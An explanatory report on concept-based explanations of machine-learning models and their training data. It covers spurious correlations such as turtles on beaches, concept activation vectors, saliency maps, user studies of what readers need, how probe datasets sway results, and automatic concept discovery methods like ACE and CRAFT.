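# Concept-based explanations of what models rely on and what their training data contains

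## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model, or the data it learned from, in terms that people already use, such as "striped", "beach background" or "refuses the request". Other explanations use the units the model computes on: pixels for an image classifier, tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). People who build or audit models use concepts because they can rarely work out what to fix from a list of important pixels.

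For example, ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has a class for the leatherback sea turtle. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) reports that about 75% of the images in this class show a beach and only about 15% show the animal underwater. Leatherbacks live at sea and come ashore mainly to nest, so the figures reflect where photographers encounter them. A classifier trained on these images may learn to treat a beach as evidence of a turtle, and then miss a turtle that is swimming.

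### Three questions about the beach

The explanation "the model associates turtles with beaches because its training data has many images of turtles on beaches" combines three claims that each need their own evidence. The claims are about what the data contains, what the model relies on, and which training images produced that reliance.

What the data contains, or its composition, can be measured by counting how often a concept appears in each class, including the classes other than the one being explained. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, so 75% comes to about 975 beach pictures of leatherbacks. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the pictures in every other class also show a beach, which adds about 13,000 more. A picture known only to show a beach would then have about a 7% chance of being a leatherback, compared with 0.1% for a picture drawn at random, so the beach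 would be useful evidence. If 75% of the pictures in every class showed a beach, the figure for leatherbacks would still be 75%, but the beach would be no evidence of a leatherback.

*Reliance* is the degree to which a model's output would change if a concept in the input changed. Suppose a classifier gives "leatherback" a probability of 0.92 for a turtle on sand, and 0.55 when an editor replaces the sand with water and leaves the turtle alone. Replacing the beach lowered the probability by 0.37 for that image. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) reports a real test on the loggerhead, ImageNet's other sea turtle class. It took the 65 loggerhead images in which one background feature was strongest, added random noise to the region showing it, and compared classifiers' accuracy before and after. ResNet-50 fell from 63 correct answers to 15, and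 EfficientNet-B7 fell from 58 to 35. Part of the difference between their drops may come from how well each network tolerates noise anywhere in a picture, which the paper corrects for when it ranks models overall. Even so, two ImageNet classifiers seem to be able to depend to quite different degrees on the same background.

So we can't tell what a model relies on just from what its training data contains. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) showed this more cleanly in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different rate of wrong captions. When no captions were wrong, the word "cab" predicted the label as well as the cab did. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, every network had used the picture more than the caption, even the one whose captions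 had always been right. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes used the caption and sometimes the picture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is whatever makes a network more likely to use the feature than the statistics alone would suggest. In its experiments, the bias towards the more available feature was greater in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and it grew with depth.

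Counts can also mislead in the other direction, because even a very rare pattern may affect a model's predictions. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class. They then measured how often adding it to a test image raised the predicted probability of that class by a set margin. When the pattern was strong random noise spread over the whole image, altering one to three images in a dataset of 50,000 or 60,000 had a marked effect. Any reasonable summary of those datasets would have left out a pattern this rare.

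The composition of the training data can still be a useful guide. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined a web collection of 400 million captioned images and two kinds of model trained on it or on similar data: CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. A simple linear relation with how often a gender and a concept occurred together in the data predicted 60–70% of the models' gender bias, leaving about a third unexplained. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) likewise allows that a network may reproduce, weaken or strengthen a skew in its data.

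It is also not possible to simply infer what the training data contains from how the model behaves. Many audits look for groups of test images on which a model fails. Choi and Lim point out that if the test set contains no turtles away from the beach, no failure appears, however unbalanced the training set is. When a failure does appear, it does not show how many training images contain the beach. Networks may also apply a pattern learned from one class to another. Singla and colleagues found a feature, probably "mountain", that is essential to the valley and volcano classes but only appears alongside the animal in the marmot and Alpine ibex classes.

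The remaining question is which data produced the reliance. The 975 pictures of turtles on beaches are the obvious candidates, but the beach is also informative because it is rare in other classes, and a model first trained on another collection may have learned the association there. Even among the beach turtles, the nine-hundredth picture may have hardly changed the model. Yang and colleagues knew the answer in their experiment because they had planted the patterns themselves and had trained comparison networks without them. Outside such experiments, people have to estimate it. Methods for *training data attribution* estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour.

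Whether relying on the beach is a fault depends on the task. Here, a *spurious correlation* is a link between a concept and a label that holds in the training data but not in the task. For a program that sorts holiday photographs much like ImageNet's, the link between beaches and turtles holds and probably helps. It does not hold for photographs from an underwater camera. Statisticians usually use "spurious" to mean that a correlation is not causal, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) shows how much the two meanings can differ. For example, the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because both follow the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and could be useful for prediction.

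Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, make the distinction in a third way. They call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object and spurious if it tends to appear alongside it, as fingers do in pictures of sticking plasters. A spurious feature can still help a model answer correctly, as when a flame identifies a matchstick that lies mostly outside the frame. But it does harm more often, since Singla and colleagues found 101 classes in which core and spurious features pointed in opposite directions on misclassified images, and in 84 of them the spurious features were associated with the error.

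### Concepts inside a network

In this report, a *concept* is a property that people can recognise and name and that many inputs share. Researchers use the term more loosely. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) also includes clusters of similar samples, representative pieces of training images and fragments of written class descriptions. The important feature of a concept is that many inputs share it. For example, "I can't help with that" and "Let's leave this one alone" are both refusals, though they have almost no words in common.

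A neural network works through its input in stages, called *layers*, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer computes for one input is its *activation*. In a layer of three numbers (ResNet-50 has one of 2,048), a turtle on a beach might give (0.2, 1.5, −0.3) and a turtle underwater (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). A *direction* in activation space is a further list of the same length, say (0, 0.8, 0.6). Multiplying it with an activation entry by entry and adding up the results measures how far the activation points that way:

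- beach turtle: 0 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.3) = 1.02
- underwater turtle: 0 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.32

If beach pictures reliably score high and other pictures score low, the direction represents "beach" at that layer. A direction obtained from examples with and without the concept is called a concept activation vector.

The examples form a *probe dataset*, a set of labelled inputs that a researcher runs through a trained model to learn how it represents a concept. The dataset can be small and does not have to come from the training data. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the network's prediction than the other concepts they tried.

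Methods in this family commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction, as Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. A direction that separates beaches from other scenes shows only that the layer carries that information. The output may not depend on it, so finding a concept inside a model does not measure how much the model relies on it.

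### Where the model looked and what it saw

An older and still very common way to explain an image classifier is the saliency map, a picture of the input in which brighter pixels matter more to the output. In its simplest form, the brightness of a pixel is the derivative ∂h/∂x, where h is the model's score for the class and x is the value of that pixel. This derivative measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. For a leatherback turtle on sand, the map might highlight the sand around the shell. This suggests that the score doesn't depend on the turtle alone, but it doesn't show whether the sand's pale colour, its grainy texture, or the line where it meets the surf mattered.

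In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) discuss a map for a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, that highlights the head, with its black eye and red stripe. A reader cannot tell from the map whether colour or shape was decisive, and maps for almost any other bird also highlight the head or upper body. When they split the same prediction into contributions from separate parts of the network, the largest came from what they interpreted, from example images, as a dotted texture, which is mostly on the torso. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives the similar example of a golf ball, whose dimples and round shape occupy the same pixels.

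A heatmap is sometimes enough to identify a feature. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap clearly covers the ground and not the water or the sky. In another, it covers both a cougar and some wires, and they could tell that the feature was the wires only after altering the image to strengthen the feature.

Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps from their caption experiment and asked how important the picture and the caption had each been to the model. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This was one artificial task with two kinds of map, so it doesn't settle how well saliency maps work in general. But it shows that people can find a map convincing while learning almost nothing from it. Newer methods tend to keep the map but draw one for each concept, as *ConEx*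 (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) does.

Explanations by training example have a similar gap. An attribution method takes one output and ranks the training examples by how much the output would change if each had counted for slightly more or less. For our turtle, the top result might be another leatherback on another beach, but the ranking wouldn't show whether the sand, the turtle or the angle of the light made it influential. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) draws this parallel with saliency maps and collects evidence that top-ranked examples often match the query only on the surface. In language tasks, the most influential examples tend to share words with the test input, and plain keyword search can rival influence-based methods at retrieving the training text behind a fact. Shared words are a poor guide to a behaviour like flattery, which can be phrased in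 many ways. The paper therefore proposes measuring which examples influenced a concept's direction inside the model instead of one particular output.

### Kinds of concept-based explanation

Poeta and colleagues divide the field by when concepts are introduced. A post-hoc method explains a model that has already been trained. For example, someone with a turtle classifier could collect beach pictures and test whether the concept "beach" affects the turtle score. A model that is explainable by design uses concepts as an intermediate step, so it might first predict "shell", "flippers" and "beach", then use those to predict the class. The second approach makes it easier to inspect how the model reaches its answer, but developers have to choose it before training, so it doesn't help with existing models.

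With either kind of model, the concepts can come from people or from an algorithm. Concepts that people choose have clear names from the start, but the list is limited to what they think to test. An auditor who tests "beach" and "ocean" will not discover that the classifier relies on a photographer's watermark. An algorithm can search the activations for recurring patterns without a list, and may find the watermark. Somebody then has to work out what each pattern represents, and people may have no word for some of them.

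Some language models now have concepts built into their design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one, Steerling, that provides three explanations for any stretch of its output: the prompt tokens that contributed most, the internal concepts that contributed most, and related passages of training data. The passages are ranked by similarity to the output's internal representation, so they are well worth investigating as possible causes, but similarity alone does not establish that a passage caused the output.

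### From labelled neurons to labelled data

Work on naming the contents of networks took its present shape in 2017, when David Bau and colleagues matched individual neurons with human labels for objects, textures and colours in *Network Dissection*. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues posted late that year and published in 2018, used directions instead of single neurons and let users supply their own concepts. Single neurons had been hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders address this problem. They are small networks that rewrite an activation as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers applied them to language models in 2023 and then to systems as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2025 Choi and Lim applied them to datasets, which produced the turtle figures. In 2026 *LatentDiff* used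 them to compare collections of millions of images, and Kowal and colleagues used them to trace behaviour back to training data. It is still unsettled how stable these dictionaries are. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well after training on far less data than usual, but that recovering the same concepts reliably takes more.

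## Deciding who the explanation is for and which concepts to use

Whether people or an algorithm supply the concepts, someone has to use the explanation. Researchers in human-centred explainable AI therefore ask what that person is trying to do and what they already know before choosing a method. Kim, Watkins and colleagues argue in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) that this order matters because explanations of image models have often reflected what researchers could compute instead of what users needed.

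How useful a finding is depends on the reader. If a turtle classifier relies on beaches, its developer can collect pictures of turtles at sea. A biologist who uses the classifier to sort pictures from an underwater camera can't retrain it, but would like to know which pictures to check by hand.

### What different readers need to know

Suppose a classifier judges from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is benign or malignant. Four kinds of reader might ask about it:

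| Reader | About the model | About its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which concepts go with its mistakes? | Which kinds of lesion or skin are rare or mislabelled? |
| Dermatologist | Which clinical signs does it use, and where is it unreliable? | Do the cases resemble the patients in this clinic? |
| Patient | Which features of my skin affected the result, and why does the clinic use this system? | Does the data include people like me? |
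| Auditor | Does it rely on anything it should not, and can someone else repeat the test? | How do diagnoses vary with skin tone, and who labelled them? |

Some research supports the first three rows. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) distinguishes developers, who want reliable models with limited biases, from end-users, who have decisions to make. For domain experts, Kim, Watkins and colleagues describe earlier studies of clinicians. Some wanted to know which features a risk model used, to make sense of its outputs. Others, who tested a prototype for cancer diagnosis, also wanted to know what it was designed for and what it was bad at. The auditor's row is based mostly on what the job requires. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, suggest journalists and people who buy systems for organisations as further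 audiences for information about training data, but they studied neither group.

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let affected people ask the questions. They recruited 24 participants through a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees lived. Each participant heard about one of two systems, an algorithm for predicting employment or a health wristband for the care of older people, and had to decide whether it should be adopted. Participants had two 15-minute periods to ask questions, which a researcher answered aloud, and saw a list of standard questions only in the second period.

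People who thought the system was risky asked about the intentions behind its deployment, while people who saw little risk asked how it worked. A concept-based explanation mostly answers questions about how a system works. From it, a job seeker can learn that a gap in employment lowered their score, but not why the agency wants to score its clients. Participants felt more confident after hearing the answers, but they had trouble judging how much they had understood, and some tried to leave the understanding to someone else.

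### What users of a bird app wanted

Kim, Watkins and colleagues studied Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In the summer of 2022 they interviewed 20 of its users for about an hour each. They chose users who ranged from complete beginners to people who work with birds, and from people who hadn't realised that the app uses AI to people who build AI systems.

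In a questionnaire, the participants seemed to want to know everything about the app's AI, but in interviews half of them indicated that they wouldn't go to much trouble to find out. All 20 wanted information that would help them use the app better, such as when it tends to fail, how confident it is in an answer, or which moment of a recording it had matched to which bird.

The interviewers then showed participants three real identifications, one right and two wrong, with four mock-up explanations of each. One was a heatmap and another was a set of similar training photographs. The third listed concepts with numerical weights, and the last drew boxes around parts of the user's photograph and matched them with typical parts ("prototypes") from training photographs. Seven participants said they would use explanations to decide when to trust the app. Twice as many said they would use them to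 get better at identifying birds themselves, and a few hoped to learn how to take photographs that the app could handle.

Fourteen people picked the prototypes as a favourite. The concepts were also popular, partly because a user can check them one at a time. If the list includes red feathers and the bird has none, the user can tell that something is wrong. But four people found concepts such as "long beak" and "white body" too general. Birders use more specific terms, such as wingbar, rump and supercilium (the stripe above the eye). Others disliked the weights, and one participant asked whether a weight of 1.7 was good.

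The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they made up the explanations. The study gives evidence about which form of explanation people like, but real explanations may be much messier. Two participants who knew the field asked whether the app recognised the listed concepts first and then the bird, or whether a separate program produced the list afterwards. Another participant worried that a convincing explanation for a wrong answer would teach people the wrong bird.

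### What lay people wanted to know about training data

Anik and Bunt started from datasheets, a standard set of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues had devised to help specialists document their datasets. They turned these into a page for ordinary users, with questions and answers under five headings: how people collected the data, the demographics of the people in it, recommended uses, known problems and general information. Seventeen people commented on an early version. They understood the answers about who had created, funded and maintained the dataset but didn't find them useful, so Anik and Bunt dropped those questions, though an auditor would probably want them.

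In the main study, 27 people with varying knowledge of machine learning read such pages for four imaginary systems. The systems for bail decisions and facial expression recognition had small, unbalanced datasets with known problems, while those for university admissions and speaker recognition had fairly balanced data. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for the others. Median fairness was 22.5 and 17.5 respectively, on a scale from 4 to 28. Knowledge of machine learning made no significant difference, though with only eight to ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate one. Four of the nine experts thought the pages would better suit people with machine-learning expertise, but nearly all the non-experts said the pages were easy to follow.

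Eighteen of the 27 called demographics the most influential part of the page. One expert explained that a rejected Indian applicant could look up the share of Indians in the data and suspect that the model had not learned about them. This suspicion infers what the model relies on from what the data contains, and the captioned cabs and cucumbers showed that the two can differ. Three experts asked for the factors behind the decisions as well before they would judge fairness.

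All of these results are people's own ratings of hypothetical systems, and there was no comparison group without an explanation. Anik and Bunt (2023) later pointed out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* that describing a dataset can also have bad effects, and proposed studying them.

Two surveys suggest that researchers now involve users more often but do not agree on how. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 user studies. They describe growing interest in explanations that people can question or adjust, although static ones still dominate. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, narrowed their search to 274 papers on healthcare applications and could use only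 82. Of the rest, 84 contained no evaluation with users, 39 had not evaluated the explanation itself, and 18 had recruited people without the relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background to evaluate a breast cancer predictor. Most studies in the field measure understanding, trust and performance but define them differently.

### Where a vocabulary can come from

The easiest vocabulary to use is one already attached to a dataset. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) lists several such datasets. Caltech-UCSD Birds has 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Broden, which combines several collections, has 1,197 concepts over 63,305 images. According to the paper, no established lexicon exists for pictures of this kind, so the datasets' creators chose the words. This seems only partly true for birds, since birders have a precise vocabulary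 and Merlin's users noticed that the mock-ups lacked it.

SkinCon uses the standard vocabulary that dermatologists learn in training. Before looking at any images, two dermatologists consulted a textbook and agreed on 48 terms for the shape, size, colour and texture of lesions, such as "plaque", "scale" and "erosion". One dermatologist then labelled 3,886 photographs. When two others independently relabelled 956 of them, they agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. If that figure includes agreement that a concept is absent, random labelling would also produce high agreement. A typical image has a little over three labels, and two people ticking that many of 48 boxes at random would agree on about 87% of the boxes.

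Despite this work, many of the terms have too few examples. In the larger part of the collection, 1,967 images show a plaque, 13 a macule and 5 an abscess. Only 22 of the 48 concepts have at least 50 images, the number Daneshjou and colleagues found they needed to represent a concept well. Some terms are also hard to apply to photographs. A flat lesion is called a macule if it is smaller than one centimetre and a patch if it is larger, but photographs often have nothing to show scale.

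Explanations that use only clinical terms also cannot show that a classifier relies on a ruler or a pen mark beside the lesion. However, others can reuse the experts' labels. For example, *DermETAS-SNA LLM* (2025) trained part of a diagnostic system on SkinCon's labels.

Knowledge graphs are databases that record how things are related, for example that a cottage is a kind of house. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) use them in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* to let a person define a concept interactively. Someone who types "house" first chooses between the building, the television drama, the music genre and the US House of Representatives. The program then fetches example pictures, and the person can switch to the broader concept "building" or the narrower "cottage" until the examples match what they had in mind.

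They compare three graphs. WordNet, which linguists maintain, has over 100,000 entries in a clear hierarchy. Wikidata has over 100 million items and links to free images and text. ConceptNet records common-sense properties, such as what a thing is made of or used for, but some of its data comes from volunteers and games, and it needs more cleaning. Common things have many images, with 31,158 of cats compared with 1,080 in Pascal, a standard labelled collection. Less common things have far fewer, and "tow truck" has 128 images and only 55 sentences of text. The concepts they tested were kinds of objects, animals, plants and sports, so it is less clear how well the approach would work for a concept like "refuses the request".

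The fourth source is a language model. Some concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and then the answer from them, have taken their lists from GPT-3 and used CLIP to match the words with images, which avoids labelling examples by hand. Tětková and colleagues object that such lists are unreliable and that asking again gives a different list. Saving the list solves the second problem. The objection about reliability was fair for GPT-3 and is weaker for current models, but even a sensible list can omit the concept that a particular classifier depends on.

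| Source | Cost | Coverage | Fit with the reader's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of an existing dataset | Almost nothing | Wide for everyday scenes, patchy elsewhere | Often too generic for specialists |
| Expert terms | High, since experts label every image | Good for common signs, poor for rare ones and accidental cues | Very good for that profession, poor for lay people |
| Knowledge graph | Low, with some checking | Very wide for kinds of things | Good, because readers choose the meaning |
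| Language model | Very low | As wide as the request | Adjustable, but a reader has to check it |

### The same model with two probe datasets

A vocabulary also needs examples, and these affect the explanation more than one might expect. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same trained network, a ResNet18 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) as the probe dataset and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

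They tried three methods. The simplest fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's answer from the concepts labelled in each picture, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts down. In one example, the explanation for "bedroom" gives 4.2 points for a bed, 0.8 for a windowpane and −0.6 for an armchair, along with 34 other weights. A picture with just those three things would score 4.2 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 4.4. The concepts with the largest weights depended heavily on the probe dataset:

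| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice-rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness-stand | mic, book, paper |

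Only the pictures and their available labels differed, since the network was the same throughout. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why "dog" appears in the explanation for cornfields. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else of the room, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A reader who saw only the Pascal column might conclude that the network recognises hockey arenas for absurd reasons, when the absurdity could be due entirely to the probe dataset.

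The second method was Network Dissection, which labels individual neurons. Of 123 neurons, about half received very different labels from the two datasets (60 in the main text, 69 in the supplement). Neuron 239, for instance, was labeled "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other. Because one neuron can respond to several things, Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the two labels could both be right, and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both. The check may miss some neurons because the datasets use different words. For example, ADE20k uses "autobus" where Pascal uses "bus", and a neuron can't be scored for a label in a dataset that lacks it.

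The third method, concept activation vectors, gave one direction per dataset for each of 32 concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between a concept's directions from different datasets was about 0.08, although each direction was good at recognising its concept within its own dataset. Two random directions in ResNet18's last layer, which has 512 numbers, typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Among five concepts picked at random, "ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.27, and "rock" had a slightly negative one.

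Tětková and colleagues later studied other networks and found better agreement. Their vectors from Wikimedia and Pascal pictures had similarities of 0.15 to 0.5. When they changed only the contrasting examples, the similarity was roughly 0.7 to 0.85. Vectors from Wikimedia pictures also recognised Pascal pictures with 65–97% accuracy in later layers. So the two directions for "cat" have something in common, but a result that depends on the exact direction may not hold for another set of pictures.

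### Concepts that are harder than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises the toilet and the bathtub and concludes that the room is a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked whether this was plausible. They trained a simple classifier for each concept on the activations of a network trained on ImageNet. They then scored concepts and scene classes by how well each classifier ranked the right pictures above the wrong ones, adjusting for how common each concept was. The median Broden concept scored 7.6 out of 100, and the median scene class scored 37.5. The gap was wider for birds, with scores of 2.3 for the attributes and 65.9 for the species.

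"Bathroom" scored 43.3. The five concepts that contributed most to its explanation all scored lower, from 39.9 for "toilet" down to 9.6 for "screen door". For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, the explanation included at least one concept that scored lower than the scene itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, and they consider this necessary for an explanation to be correct.

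That seems a little too strict, because several weak cues can add up to a good one. If a network had five independent cues for a bathroom, each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them would be right 84% of the time, making the answer more reliable than any single cue. A concept that is hard to recognise is still a reason for suspicion, because a classifier that can barely recognise screen doors is poor evidence that the network uses them.

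### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers, most with little knowledge of machine learning, to test how many concepts people could manage. Those given concept-based explanations ticked the concepts they saw in each photograph, watched the scores of four possible scenes change, and guessed the model's answer. With 8 concepts to check, they found 72% of those present and took about 17 seconds per image. With 16 they found 61%, and with 32 they found 57% and took 46 seconds. People given concepts guessed the model's answer barely better than those who had seen only example pictures.

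The participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each matched the model. Only 6% chose 64, while 21% chose 32, 33% chose 16 and 28% chose 8, which leaves about 12% for 4. The recommendation to show at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds some methods use, is based on these choices. The exact limit depends partly on the options offered, which included nothing between 32 and 64. Nearly three-quarters of people wanted 16 or fewer, so 16 may be the better limit for lay readers. Developers looking for a fault might be willing to read more.

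### Choosing concepts and a probe dataset

These findings suggest a procedure. Suppose that the reader is the biologist with the underwater camera.

1. Write down the decision that the explanation should help with, and which pictures it concerns. Here the decision is which of the classifier's answers to check by hand.
2. Ask a few biologists to describe some of the pictures, including ones the classifier gets wrong, and collect their words. A knowledge graph or a language model can fill gaps. Then add things that no biologist would count as evidence, such as a diver's hand, a date stamp or a beach.
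3. Choose probe images to suit the question. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend images that resemble the training data, which makes sense for finding out what the model learned. To find out how it will behave underwater, underwater pictures are better. In both cases the examples of "beach" should include beaches without turtles, or the direction for "beach" may partly represent turtles.
4. Measure how well the probe images suit the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept their scene network fixed, retrained only its last layer on the probe images, and tested how often the result reproduced the original network's answers. It did so for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. An explanation restricted to labelled concepts can hardly do better. With bird pictures much like the training data, a bird classifier reached 89.3%. If the figure is low, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025), in *What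 is Different Between These Datasets?*, offer a framework for explaining how two datasets differ.
5. Gather enough examples. Daneshjou and colleagues found little gain beyond 50 per concept, while Tětková and colleagues had unstable results for some concepts at 50 and better ones from about 200. Test each concept on images held back for the purpose, and drop or redefine those that a simple classifier cannot recognise.
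6. Repeat the analysis with a second set of images, and be wary of any concept that matters in only one of them.
7. Show the biologist the 16 or so concepts that matter most, and keep the full list for anyone who audits the work.

None of these steps guarantees that the list includes what the model actually relies on. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score that helps with this. It uses only the concept scores of each picture, meaning how far its activation points in each concept's direction, and asks how well the best possible predictor could do from those alone:

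completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of pictures from ten equally common classes, where guessing would be right for 10%. If predictions from the concept scores alone are right for 58%, completeness is (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.6. The model must be using something that the list of concepts leaves out.

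The completeness score can be low even when most of the concepts have been found, so it doesn't measure the share found. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that reports whether an odd number of features is present, where each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. Completeness is 1 when the list includes every feature but falls to 0 when one is missing, because the missing feature decides the answer every time. The score can also be too high. In a layer of 512 numbers, any 512 independent directions contain all the information in the activation, so even meaningless directions would score 1. For this reason, it helps to compute the score for an equal number of random directions and count only the improvement over that.

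When the score is low, the biologists should look at the pictures that the model gets right and the concept-only predictor gets wrong. If most of these have the same photographer's watermark, "watermark" belongs on the list. If the biologists can't see what the pictures have in common, an automatic search for concepts may still find it.

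## Finding concepts automatically and naming them

Methods that search for concepts automatically differ mainly in how they define a concept inside the network. It may be a cluster of similar activations, a component that combines with others, a group of related directions, or one direction out of tens of thousands.

### Clustering pieces of pictures

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which finds the concepts in one class of an image classifier. To apply it to leatherback turtles, a developer would:

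1. Collect about 50 pictures of the class and cut each into segments, which are patches of similar colour and texture. ACE cuts every picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, because small segments tend to capture textures and large ones capture parts or whole objects. Fifty pictures give 50 × (15 + 50 + 80) = 7,250 segments.
2. Stretch each segment to the size the network expects, fill any gaps with a plain colour, and record the network's activation.
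3. Group segments whose activations lie close together. Each group is a candidate concept.
4. Remove segments that fit their group badly and groups that come from very few pictures. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so it forms a group, while ACE discards grass that appears in only one.
5. Score how much each remaining group matters to the class, using concept activation vectors.

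Ghorbani and colleagues ran this method on 100 ImageNet classes. The top concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked contained a jersey. They also showed 30 people sets of six segments and asked which one didn't belong. People were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that humans had labelled. But when people had to describe a concept in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. It seems easier to see that some segments belong together than to agree on what they show.

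A stretched segment of sand on a plain background doesn't resemble anything in the training data, so its activation may partly reflect the stretching and the added background. ACE also puts each segment in exactly one group, although a segment can show both sand and shell. And it doesn't measure how much information it loses by removing outliers.

### Splitting activations into parts that add up

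Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, dealt with the first two problems by using rectangular crops, which many networks already see during training, and by treating each crop as a mixture of concepts. They stack the activations of all the crops into a table A, with one row per crop, and look for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

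Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept is in one crop. The method, called non-negative matrix factorisation, chooses U and W to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. Suppose "sand" has the direction (0, 2, 1) and "shell" has (3, 0, 1). A crop with 0.5 of sand and 1 of shell then has the activation 0.5 × (0, 2, 1) + 1 × (3, 0, 1) = (3, 1, 1.5).

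Because the amounts can't be negative, parts can only be added together, which tends to produce parts people recognise. If negative amounts were allowed, the best fit might describe the crop as a lot of beach minus some sky. The constraint also requires activations that aren't negative, as in the many networks that replace negative values with zero.

The choice of layer also affects which concepts are found. Layers near the output tend to merge features that indicate the same class, so one "concept" found there may mix several different ones. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which an unclear concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which can separate the concept into sub-concepts.

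Fel and colleagues choose pictures by the model's answer instead of the true label, so the pictures include its mistakes. In one mistake, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. An ordinary heatmap of the same picture didn't explain the mistake.

### Concepts with more than one direction

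"Beach" may not fit into one direction, since sand can be pale or dark and wet or dry. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) therefore lets a concept occupy a subspace, meaning all combinations of a few directions. It first groups activations so that each group lies close to its own small subspace, then finds the few directions along which each group varies most. Any part of the activation space that no concept covers goes into a remainder.

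At the last layer before the output, the class score is a weighted sum of the activation's values, so this splits the score exactly. A leatherback score of 8.0 might consist of 5.1 from "shell", 2.2 from "beach", 0.9 from "flippers" and −0.2 from the remainder. A large remainder would show that the concepts leave out something the model uses.

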